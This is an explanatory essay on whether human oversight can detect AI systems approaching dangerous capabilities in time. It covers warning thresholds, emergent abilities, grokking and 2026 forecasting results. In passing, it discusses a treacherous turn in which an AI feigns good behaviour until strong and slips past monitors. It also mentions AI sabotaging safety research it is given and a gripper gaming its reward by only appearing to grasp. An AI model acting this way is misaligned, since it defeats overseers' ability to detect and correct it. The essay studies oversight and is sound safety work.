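# Would humans notice in time? Whether oversight can be relied on to detect an AI system nearing a dangerous capability

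## The assumption, who makes it, and what must be true for it to hold

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems expect that some future system will be able to do harm on a large scale. It might break into well-defended computer networks, or speed up AI research until people no longer control it. Researchers call such abilities dangerous capabilities. Most plans for developing AI safely assume that people will notice when a system comes close to a dangerous capability and will step in before it gets there.

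AI systems need watching because developers learn what they can do largely by trying them out. At the centre of each system is a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Nobody writes the model's abilities in one by one. They come from training, a long computation that adjusts those numbers, over enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs score well. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the company's largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

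An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For hacking, it might be a set of simulated networks for the model to break into. The score depends partly on how much effort the testers put into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task when asked once may pass it with better instructions, suitable software or further training. Elicitation takes more work now that many models run as agents, which use tools over many steps and so have many more ways to succeed than models that only answer questions.

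Developers and governments can compare test scores with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they have said they will act. An early-warning threshold is set lower, to leave time to prepare after a model crosses it. Google DeepMind (2024) uses this arrangement in its safety framework. It promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level, and to design them with a "safety buffer" to allow for improvement between rounds of tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in most of the policies it covered. Nine of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, also dealt with how often to test.

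Some commitments rely on the assumption without mentioning tests. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The company can keep that promise only if someone notices the shift.

### Six links

The assumption is really a chain of claims, and it needs all of them:

1. A sign exists before the danger does, such as a weaker form of the ability or a smaller failure.
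2. Somebody measures it.
3. The measurement is honest, meaning that the score reflects what the model can really do.
4. Somebody recognises what the result means.
5. Somebody with the power to stop or change the work acts.
6. The action comes in time.

The links up to and including recognition make up noticing, and the remaining two make up intervening. Either half can fail while the other works. A company may interpret its results correctly but carry on because a rival is about to release something better. Or it may be ready to stop at a day's notice but never see a result showing that it should.

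A chain of six conditions can easily fail even if each one is likely to hold. If each holds nine times in ten and failures are independent, all six hold together only about 53% of the time (0.9^6). The nine in ten is invented, and independence is doubtful, since a company that tests carelessly probably reads its results carelessly too, so failures would tend to occur together. Testers also usually get more than one chance, and a sign they miss in March may turn up again in June, though that only helps if June is early enough.

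### The timing condition

That last requirement is easy to write down:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time from first sign to danger

The time to notice runs from when a warning sign first exists to when somebody sees and understands it. The lead time runs from then until the danger arrives, and people have to both decide and act within it.

Suppose a developer scores its models on a hacking evaluation that runs from 0 to 100, where a model at 100 could break into defended networks unaided. The early-warning threshold is 60. The developer tests every three months, so at worst its models pass 60 the day after a test and nobody knows for three months. Managers then take one month to decide on a response, and engineers take four to build the safeguards, so the safeguards could be ready as late as eight months after the models pass 60.

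If scores rise by 4 points a month, the 40 points between warning and danger take ten months to cover, and the safeguards are ready two months early. At 8 points a month, the same 40 points take five months. The developer still learns of the crossing in month three and decides in month four, but the dangerous capability arrives in month five, three months before the safeguards are ready. The test worked both times, and nobody was slower or more careless in the second case.

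Testing more often would not be enough. With monthly tests the total falls to six months, which is still too long, and even with instant results the work would take five months, exactly the time available. The developer could build the safeguards beforehand. It could also move the early-warning threshold below 36, because eight months at 8 points a month comes to 64 points, but an alarm set that low will go off while models are still far from dangerous, and people may learn to ignore it. The remaining option is a response quicker than engineering, such as halting training or withdrawing a model. Joseph Carlsmith notes in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that some decisions, like recalling a product, take very little time.

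### Why expect a warning at all

This arithmetic doesn't matter if the danger comes without warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised that possibility with the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on other goals once it is strong enough to succeed. Ben Garfinkel, who was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, made one of the most careful arguments on the other side in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

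Garfinkel was responding to the worry that training might leave a system with goals its developers never intended. If progress is gradual, he replied, such a problem should come to light "well before the point where it's catastrophic". Carlsmith quotes the remark and thinks relying on it is overoptimistic. Although the remark is about goals, the reasoning also applies to capabilities, because it depends on weaker versions of a problem appearing before stronger ones.

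Garfinkel gave several reasons to expect that. People can project gradual trends forward, so nobody expects computers to be 10,000 times faster tomorrow. Small failures should also come before large ones, and one had already occurred. Researchers training a simulated robotic gripper found that it had learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be handling the object. Developers could try out remedies on crude systems like that one and adjust the remedies as the systems improved. They would also have better AI tools for inspecting other AI by the time they needed them.

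Garfinkel's answer to the treacherous turn depends on the number of AI systems. Even if systems got away with deception 90% of the time, people would catch some of them in a world full of AI systems. With a one-in-ten chance of detection each time, 44 independent attempts make at least one catch 99% likely. The assumption of independence is weak, because a thousand copies of one model, all watched by the same kind of monitor, may well slip past it in the same way, which would make them closer to a single attempt.

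Garfinkel also cited climate change as a problem that people saw coming and have not handled well, but thought the world much better off for having seen it. Garfinkel conceded that faster and more sudden progress would leave less time to notice anything. Garfinkel imagined change unfolding over decades and put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, calling the number somewhat made up. If AI made human labour irrelevant within ten years, Garfinkel said, something "pretty jumpy" would have happened. Those ten years end in 2030, and Google DeepMind now finds it plausible that developers will have built very powerful AI by then. So a company can accept Garfinkel's conclusion while no longer expecting the slow pace that made it reassuring.

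The roboticist Rodney Brooks had reached a similar view on different grounds. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) criticised "Hollywood scenarios", in which the world stays the same except for one astonishing new machine, because real technologies don't arrive that way. He argued that long before any machine that was both superintelligent and set on getting rid of people, there would be less intelligent and merely belligerent ones, before those some really grumpy ones, and before those some that were just annoying. People would change the machines and the world around them along the way.

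In the same essay, Brooks admitted that nobody saw the success of deep learning coming, though the technique behind modern AI had been thirty years in the making. More such leaps were possible, and no law determined how often they would occur. Brooks also thought human-like AI was very far off, and noted that no program of the day could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first course. Nine years later, Pachocki describes models that operate computers and carry out research projects. This doesn't refute the argument about grumpy machines, which concerns the order of events, but readers can no longer assume, as Brooks's could, that there will be plenty of time between one kind of machine and the next.

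### Google DeepMind's version

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its technical safety plans, gives the most exact statement of the assumption by a developer. It calls the assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with increases in computing power, data and research effort, without large sudden jumps.

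This assumption lets the company test its safety methods on today's models and find the flaws as capabilities improve. The company can also prepare for the abilities it foresees over the next few steps of growth and put off preparing for the rest. If a model jumped in one step from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues think it very likely that they would have failed to foresee some major problem.

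They allow for some surprises, provided that a model doesn't go from hopeless to reliable at a task in one jump. Surprises must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort and confined to narrow abilities, because a model that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still lack other abilities that a real plan requires.

The evidence they offer is fairly good for broad measures. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting. Owen (2024) was less accurate, with errors of up to 20 points when projecting broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power. In the hacking example above, an error that size would equal half the gap between the warning level and the dangerous level. Individual tasks are harder to predict than averages, and a dangerous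 capability may be much more like an individual task.

Shah and colleagues caution that many of the studies behind their claim vary only the size of the model and hold elicitation, the method of using it, fixed. If somebody outside the company found a much better way of using a model already on sale, its users would suddenly have abilities that no safety test had covered. Shah and colleagues also count on users as extra observers, who are likely to discover abilities that the developer missed. But by the time a user discovers such an ability, it is already available to the public.

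The most important limit, which they state themselves, is that continuity in their sense holds relative to inputs such as research effort, but not necessarily relative to calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow explosively, leaving "very little calendar time" to notice and react.

They illustrate this with a growth model from economics. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The model then reduces to

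d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^γ

where *k* is a constant and γ captures how strongly progress feeds on itself. When γ equals 1, every doubling of *A* takes the same time. When γ is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−γ) times as long as the one before. At γ = 1.5 that fraction is about 0.71, so after two doublings the time has halved. An early-warning threshold set one doubling short of the danger would then give five months where it used to give ten. This is the failure in the hacking example, and the curve has no jump in it anywhere. Whether γ really exceeds 1 is unsettled. The estimates that Shah and colleagues cite fall a little on the low side for computer chess and on the high side for several other kinds of software, without being statistically conclusive.

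They propose having AI do more of the safety work, so that noticing, deciding and acting also speed up. This might keep the inequality true, but it relies on the kind of system being monitored to do part of the monitoring. They acknowledge that an AI with the wrong goals could sabotage the research it does.

### What "gradual" can mean

Much of the disagreement about this assumption is over the word "continuous". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment and now sees a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that in such a "continuous world", releasing each system is the way to learn how to make the next one safe.

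*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but representing only its author's views, objects that forecasters use "continuous" to mean on trend rather than slow. It points out that the same OpenAI page predicts a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, with the change beginning within a few years. A forecast of continuous progress can be right even if nobody has enough time to respond. Carlsmith calls a rise in capability "fast" if it happens very rapidly and "discontinuous" if it outruns what past trends would have predicted, so a rise can be fast without being discontinuous. The objection seems correct, and it applies to anyone who infers "plenty of warning" from "no sudden jumps" without checking the pace.

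OpenAI has become less confident. Pachocki writes that it is getting harder to understand exactly how capable the models are. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which is the company's main method of monitoring, is also becoming less dependable. Pachocki therefore hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. This amounts to lengthening the right-hand side of the inequality because the left will not shrink fast enough.

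Garfinkel and Brooks argue that gradual progress puts people on their guard, because a mild version of each problem arrives first. People who doubt the assumption also point to gradual progress, but argue that small steps are easy to overlook. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, and testers use the previous model as their baseline, each comparison can look unremarkable while the total change becomes very large.

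## Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew

Gradual progress warns testers only if they can see it. In 2022, two groups of researchers reported that language models, which learn by predicting text, had gained some abilities without any visible build-up. As developers trained larger models, scores on certain tests stayed close to those of random guessing until one model suddenly did far better. If dangerous capabilities arrive like that, the assumption that humans would notice in time fails, because testers would have no weaker form of the ability to find first.

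### Smooth averages and sudden skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how language models improve predictably overall as they grow but can gain particular skills abruptly. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, falls very regularly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A simple formula, called a scaling law, fits this fall over several orders of magnitude. The pace can change, though, and by METR's calculation OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before. Particular skills followed no such formula. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version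 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion version scored 60%.

They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. Loss is an average over everything people write, and three-digit addition is a tiny part of that, so a model's addition can change a great deal while its loss hardly moves. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. They also noted that a model accepts any input, so an ability can go unknown until somebody happens to ask for it.

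The addition scores are a little less alarming than they look on a graph. A score of 8% was already a sign that the ability was developing. The jump looked sudden partly because there was no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example to follow, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault and that a different design might do better. But a larger model was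 enough. Google's PaLM, which had the same broad design and was trained with about eight times as much computation, later scored above chance.

Size also explained only part of when abilities appeared. On 14 tasks, a PaLM version with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and design differences as possible reasons. A developer therefore can't assume a model is safe just because it is smaller than one in which an ability appeared.

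### How the scoring rule can make a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets four digits right, an all-or-nothing rule gives it zero, the same mark as for gibberish. Suppose a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word) correctly with probability *p*, and an answer needs *L* correct tokens in a row. Then

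chance of a fully correct answer ≈ *p*^*L*

and this can stay close to zero for a long time while *p* climbs steadily.

The same formula works for any task in which every step must succeed. Take a break-in that needs 20 steps:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Average number of failed steps in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

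Raising the per-step success rate from 0.80 to 0.90 adds about 11 points to the middle column, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 70. The right-hand column falls in proportion to the errors, with no sudden change. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden. At 0.70 per step, the model completes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts, so a team that made 100 attempts would most likely see no successes and might conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

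In one of three tests of the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same answers in two ways. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability appeared suddenly as the models grew. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

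"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed examples had come. More than 92% of those examples appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump were rescored with a rule that gives credit for the probability a model places on the right answer, the jumps disappeared. The paper also warned that a few curves will look like jumps by chance, since some 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models produce about 88,000 curves.

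In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce a jump on purpose. Networks that read handwritten digits get steadily better as they grow, and nobody had reported sudden abilities in image models. But when the researchers gave credit only for reading a whole set of digits correctly, a sudden jump in ability appeared there too.

This is good evidence that scoring rules can produce jumps and that they produced many of the famous ones, but it doesn't show that they produced all of them. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance, but Wei and colleagues couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise. Later work found jumps that remain under a gentler scoring rule, as the experiments on fine-tuning below show. Schaeffer and colleagues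 wrote that nobody should take their paper to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Stanford HAI, their university's AI institute, nevertheless made a much bigger claim when it described the result under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

### What a smooth measure is worth to a safety team

If an attacker must complete all 20 steps to break into a hospital's network, the steep curve for completing the whole attack reflects the danger, even though the attacker's skill at each step rose gradually. A forecaster can use the smooth curve for individual steps to predict the steep one, but needs to know a good deal to do so.

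The forecast requires a precise measurement of the per-step success rate. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that succeeds 97% of the time completes it 54% of the time, so a two-point error in the measurement becomes an 18-point error in the forecast. The steps also have to be independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue even of tokens. An agent that has misunderstood the network at step three will probably go wrong at step four as well.

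Retries change this calculation even more. Suppose a model succeeds at each step of a 20-step task 80% of the time, and new software lets it notice a failed step and try once more. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, success per step rises to 96% (1 − 0.2²), and success at the whole task rises from 1% to 44% without any change to the model. Shah and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their evidence for smooth progress.

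Evaluators also have to choose the right thing to measure. The choice is obvious for addition, because anybody can count the correct digits. It is much less obvious for an ability like talking an employee into handing over a password, or running a research project without help, because people don't agree on what the steps are. And Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth curves after the fact, for abilities that everybody already knew the large models had. A sign may well have existed all along, but a safety team would have had to pick it out beforehand from many other measurements.

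### Progress hidden inside the network

Experiments on very small networks show that an ability can build up with little sign of it in the scores. They follow one network through its training rather than comparing finished models of different sizes, so they are only an analogy for emergent abilities in large models. But researchers can examine the inside of these networks and see what was changing while the scores stayed flat.

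Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In one experiment, they trained it on half of a table of divisions on a 97-hour clock and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, it answered nearly all the training examples correctly. It showed very little sign of skill on the test examples until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. They called this delayed success grokking. Someone who stopped watching at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

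Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. Their network learned to add on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 makes 7, from 30% of the possible sums. They examined the finished network and found that it had taught itself a method from trigonometry. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations. For a sum *a* + *b*, its score for each possible answer *c* is roughly a total of five waves of the form

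cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

and all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

Once they knew the five waves, they could measure how far the method had developed in copies of the network saved at different stages of training. One measure, which they call restricted loss, is the network's error when they delete everything except the five waves. Another, excluded loss, is its error on the training examples when they delete only the five waves, and it rises as the network comes to depend on those waves.

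Over the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised its examples without using the waves. From about 1,400 to 9,400, its ordinary error on unseen sums stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, because the network was building the general method alongside the memorised answers. The error on unseen sums dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000, when the general method was already in place and the network was removing the memorised answers. It removed them because training penalises large weights (another name for parameters), and the general method needs less weight than a long list of answers.

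So for some 8,000 passes the network made steady progress that no test of its answers would have picked up. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five waves, and they needed the waves to see the progress, which is discouraging for a safety team. The analysis also took a lot of manual effort and applies to one task. They say they have no general way to predict when the sudden change will come. Nearly four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of AI models, still says that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the model. It still gives grokking as the most complete demonstration.

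*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) had found a similar build-up in a puzzle known as sparse parity. The network receives a string of, say, 50 random bits, and the right answer depends on whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd or even. Somebody who knows only two of the positions still does no better than a coin toss. The networks stayed near 50% accuracy for most of their training and then quickly solved the puzzle.

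Barak and colleagues argue that training pushes the weights for the secret positions slightly differently from the others from the start, and that this small difference builds up. From outside, the process looks like blind search that finally got lucky, but blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of their million training runs did. For a simplified network, they proved that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the training time.

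A simple measure shows the progress here: the largest change in any weight since training began. It grows while accuracy is still flat, and grows differently when the network has only noise to learn from. Unlike the measures for grokking, it doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, but it shows only that the network is learning something, not what. The weights of a language model that is learning thousands of things at once are always changing, so a measure like this would probably be of little use as an alarm.

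### Predicting an ability early by fine-tuning

A more practical approach is to make the ability appear earlier. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could use models that scored at chance on a task to predict when larger models would succeed. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples make it appear in even weaker ones.

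They used an open family of models called OpenLLaMA and four standard tests. The version with 3 billion parameters was at or near chance on all four, and the versions with 7 and 13 billion learned to do them. Snell and colleagues saved copies of the smallest version at many points in its training and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. They then fitted a curve to the results:

*E* = *k* × log(*D*)^α + *C*

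Here *E* is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, *D* is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants they estimated from the data. To predict what happens without fine-tuning, they extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. They checked the four predictions against the two larger versions, and all were close.

They also measured how early they could have made each prediction, by leaving out the stronger copies. The first model to show the ability on MMLU used 4.3 times as much computation as the method needed. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

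How many months of warning this gives depends on how fast developers scale up. If a developer's training runs grew fourfold each year, the longest of these warnings would come about a year ahead and the shortest between five and six months ahead. More efficient training methods would shorten the warnings. The developer in the earlier hacking example needed as much as eight months, which is longer than the warnings for two of the four tasks.

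Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming problems in a test called APPS. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The researchers predicted, but had no way to check, that the ability would most likely appear at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) if Meta kept training on the same data.

Their work also bears on the dispute about scoring. On MMLU and the common-sense questions, they replaced all-or-nothing marking with the probability that the models gave to the right answer. The jumps remained, although Schaeffer and colleagues had seen jumps disappear under this kind of scoring. The paper acknowledges that the method has limits. It could not predict nearly as far ahead as OpenAI, which had reported predicting the performance of a model trained with a thousand times more compute, on tasks where smaller models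 were already improving. The method might not carry over to models with a different design, or to agents that have to combine many skills. A safety team would also need examples of the dangerous task done properly, often a few hundred.

### The dispute in late 2026

An October 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence best fits a mixed answer, in which harsh scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them. Newer studies mostly examine how well researchers can predict scores on particular tasks, and for some time the results were discouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.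 *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly distinguishes controlled experiments, where accuracy often follows simple rules, from realistic conditions, where it frequently doesn't. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

Chance may partly explain why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. One test was whether the models could add longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one good and one poor, with little in between. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on which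 group each model fell into. Companies can rarely afford to train their largest model more than once, so they would not see how much its results vary by chance.

The most encouraging result came in November 2026 from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. When small models score zero on a test, they make the test easier by giving help. They might show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each word it writes. Accuracy turns out to rise smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as extra size. In its simplest form their rule is

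accuracy = σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

where *C* is the logarithm of the training computation, *H* is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and the βs are constants. They fit the rule to small models with help, then set *H* to zero and read off the score of a large model without any.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used only small models to predict how a model trained with 1,000 times more computation than the largest of them would score on GSM8K. The model scored 25.9%. Their prediction was within 3 points of that, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, their method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. They predicted across a far larger gap in computation than Snell and colleagues did, and they mention warning safety teams about dangerous capabilities as one use for the method.

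They haven't yet tried it on one; the large models in these tests already existed. The tests covered mathematics and exam questions, although the researchers expect hints to help with long tasks for agents too. The hints have to come from a worked solution or a stronger model. The method in *Before They Can Solve* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, similarly needs records of other agents' successful attempts. It uses them to rank unfinished models by how well they will later fix software, before the models can complete such a job themselves. For ten pairs of models, the ranking agreed closely with the later results.

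Human experts could write out solutions for many kinds of hacking, so a developer could start making such forecasts now. Forecasting would be harder for an ability like running AI research without human control, because nobody has a worked solution to show the model.

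## Trend lines that ran late: forecasts and capability jumps in 2026

Most people who plan for dangerous AI can't run experiments on small models, so they use the simpler method of assuming that AI will keep improving at roughly the same pace. A government may use such a forecast to decide when a law has to be ready, and a developer may use one to decide when to start building safeguards. Enough of the dates forecast in 2024 and 2025 have now passed to show how much warning those forecasts would have given.

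### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Several of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey that Todd had joined. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events).

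Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
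| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First famous unsolved maths problem solved by AI | Survey of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

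Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests in the table, but still didn't expect models to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. They reached roughly that level more than three years earlier. A developer that needs eight months to build safeguards wouldn't have them ready in time if it planned around a forecast that far off.

Todd gives two reasons for the early misses. The first is that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. The second is that exponential growth was mistaken for linear growth. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in four months. A straight line and a doubling curve both fit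 the scores at this early stage, when a warning would be most useful. But the straight line predicts 8% after a year and 12% after 20 months, while the doubling curve predicts 16% and 64%.

The miss on mathematics was of a different kind. In the December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take about 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that models might do well on hard problems with known answers and still lack new ideas. No trend in test scores could have settled whether models could have new ideas, because the tests contained only problems that people had already solved. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt,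 the former head of Google, did predict such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the misses are less independent than they look, because if AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts about maths, programming and revenue will all be too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Still, the ranking of the groups is a problem for anyone who hopes to notice danger in time, because the people who came closest on the pace of AI had a commercial interest, which gave a sensible reader in 2025 good reason to discount their forecasts.

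### Forecasters who came close

The best-known aggressive forecast of recent years, *AI 2027*, has held up fairly well. Published in April 2025, the scenario describes AI automating all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimating in February 2026 that measured progress was running at about 65% of its pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which means that something the scenario places a year away would take 16 months. Other ways of averaging the same predictions gave figures up to 84%, and they judged most of their descriptions of events to be on schedule.

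Some of their predictions overestimated the pace of progress. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also guessed too high, predicting 88% by the end of the year, when the result was 81%. So underestimating AI was common in this period but far from universal.

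METR's time horizon is the closest thing the field has to a standard trend line. It measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The 80% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. According to Todd, most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of the year, which still looked right in October. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the rate predicted by the central version of their 2025 model. However, the graph they originally published contained an error and showed a much steeper curve, and actual growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

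Whether the time-horizon trend held depends on which part of the record a forecaster used. METR had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Each rate fits part of the record well. The analysis projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already devoting a large share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

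The measure is also becoming harder to use. METR added longer tasks to its test in the 2026 update because a test can't locate the limit of a model that passes nearly all of its tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. A forecaster can therefore be right about the trend and still be unable to track it as capabilities approach dangerous levels.

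### A bend in OpenAI's loss curve

Developers hold a kind of evidence that outside forecasters usually lack, which is the pretraining loss of each new model. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its own record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare models by this measure and use it to set shared safety standards. The quantity on the graph is called log-perplexity, and for a text of *N* tokens it is

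log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measured 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training.

Two days later, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 points, plotted by release date. They excluded a further model that OpenAI had not released. The lines fitted best when joined at February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, it fell by about 0.12 in nine months of 2026, more than in the previous four years (about 0.09). Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each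 further reduction in loss normally takes more computation than the last.

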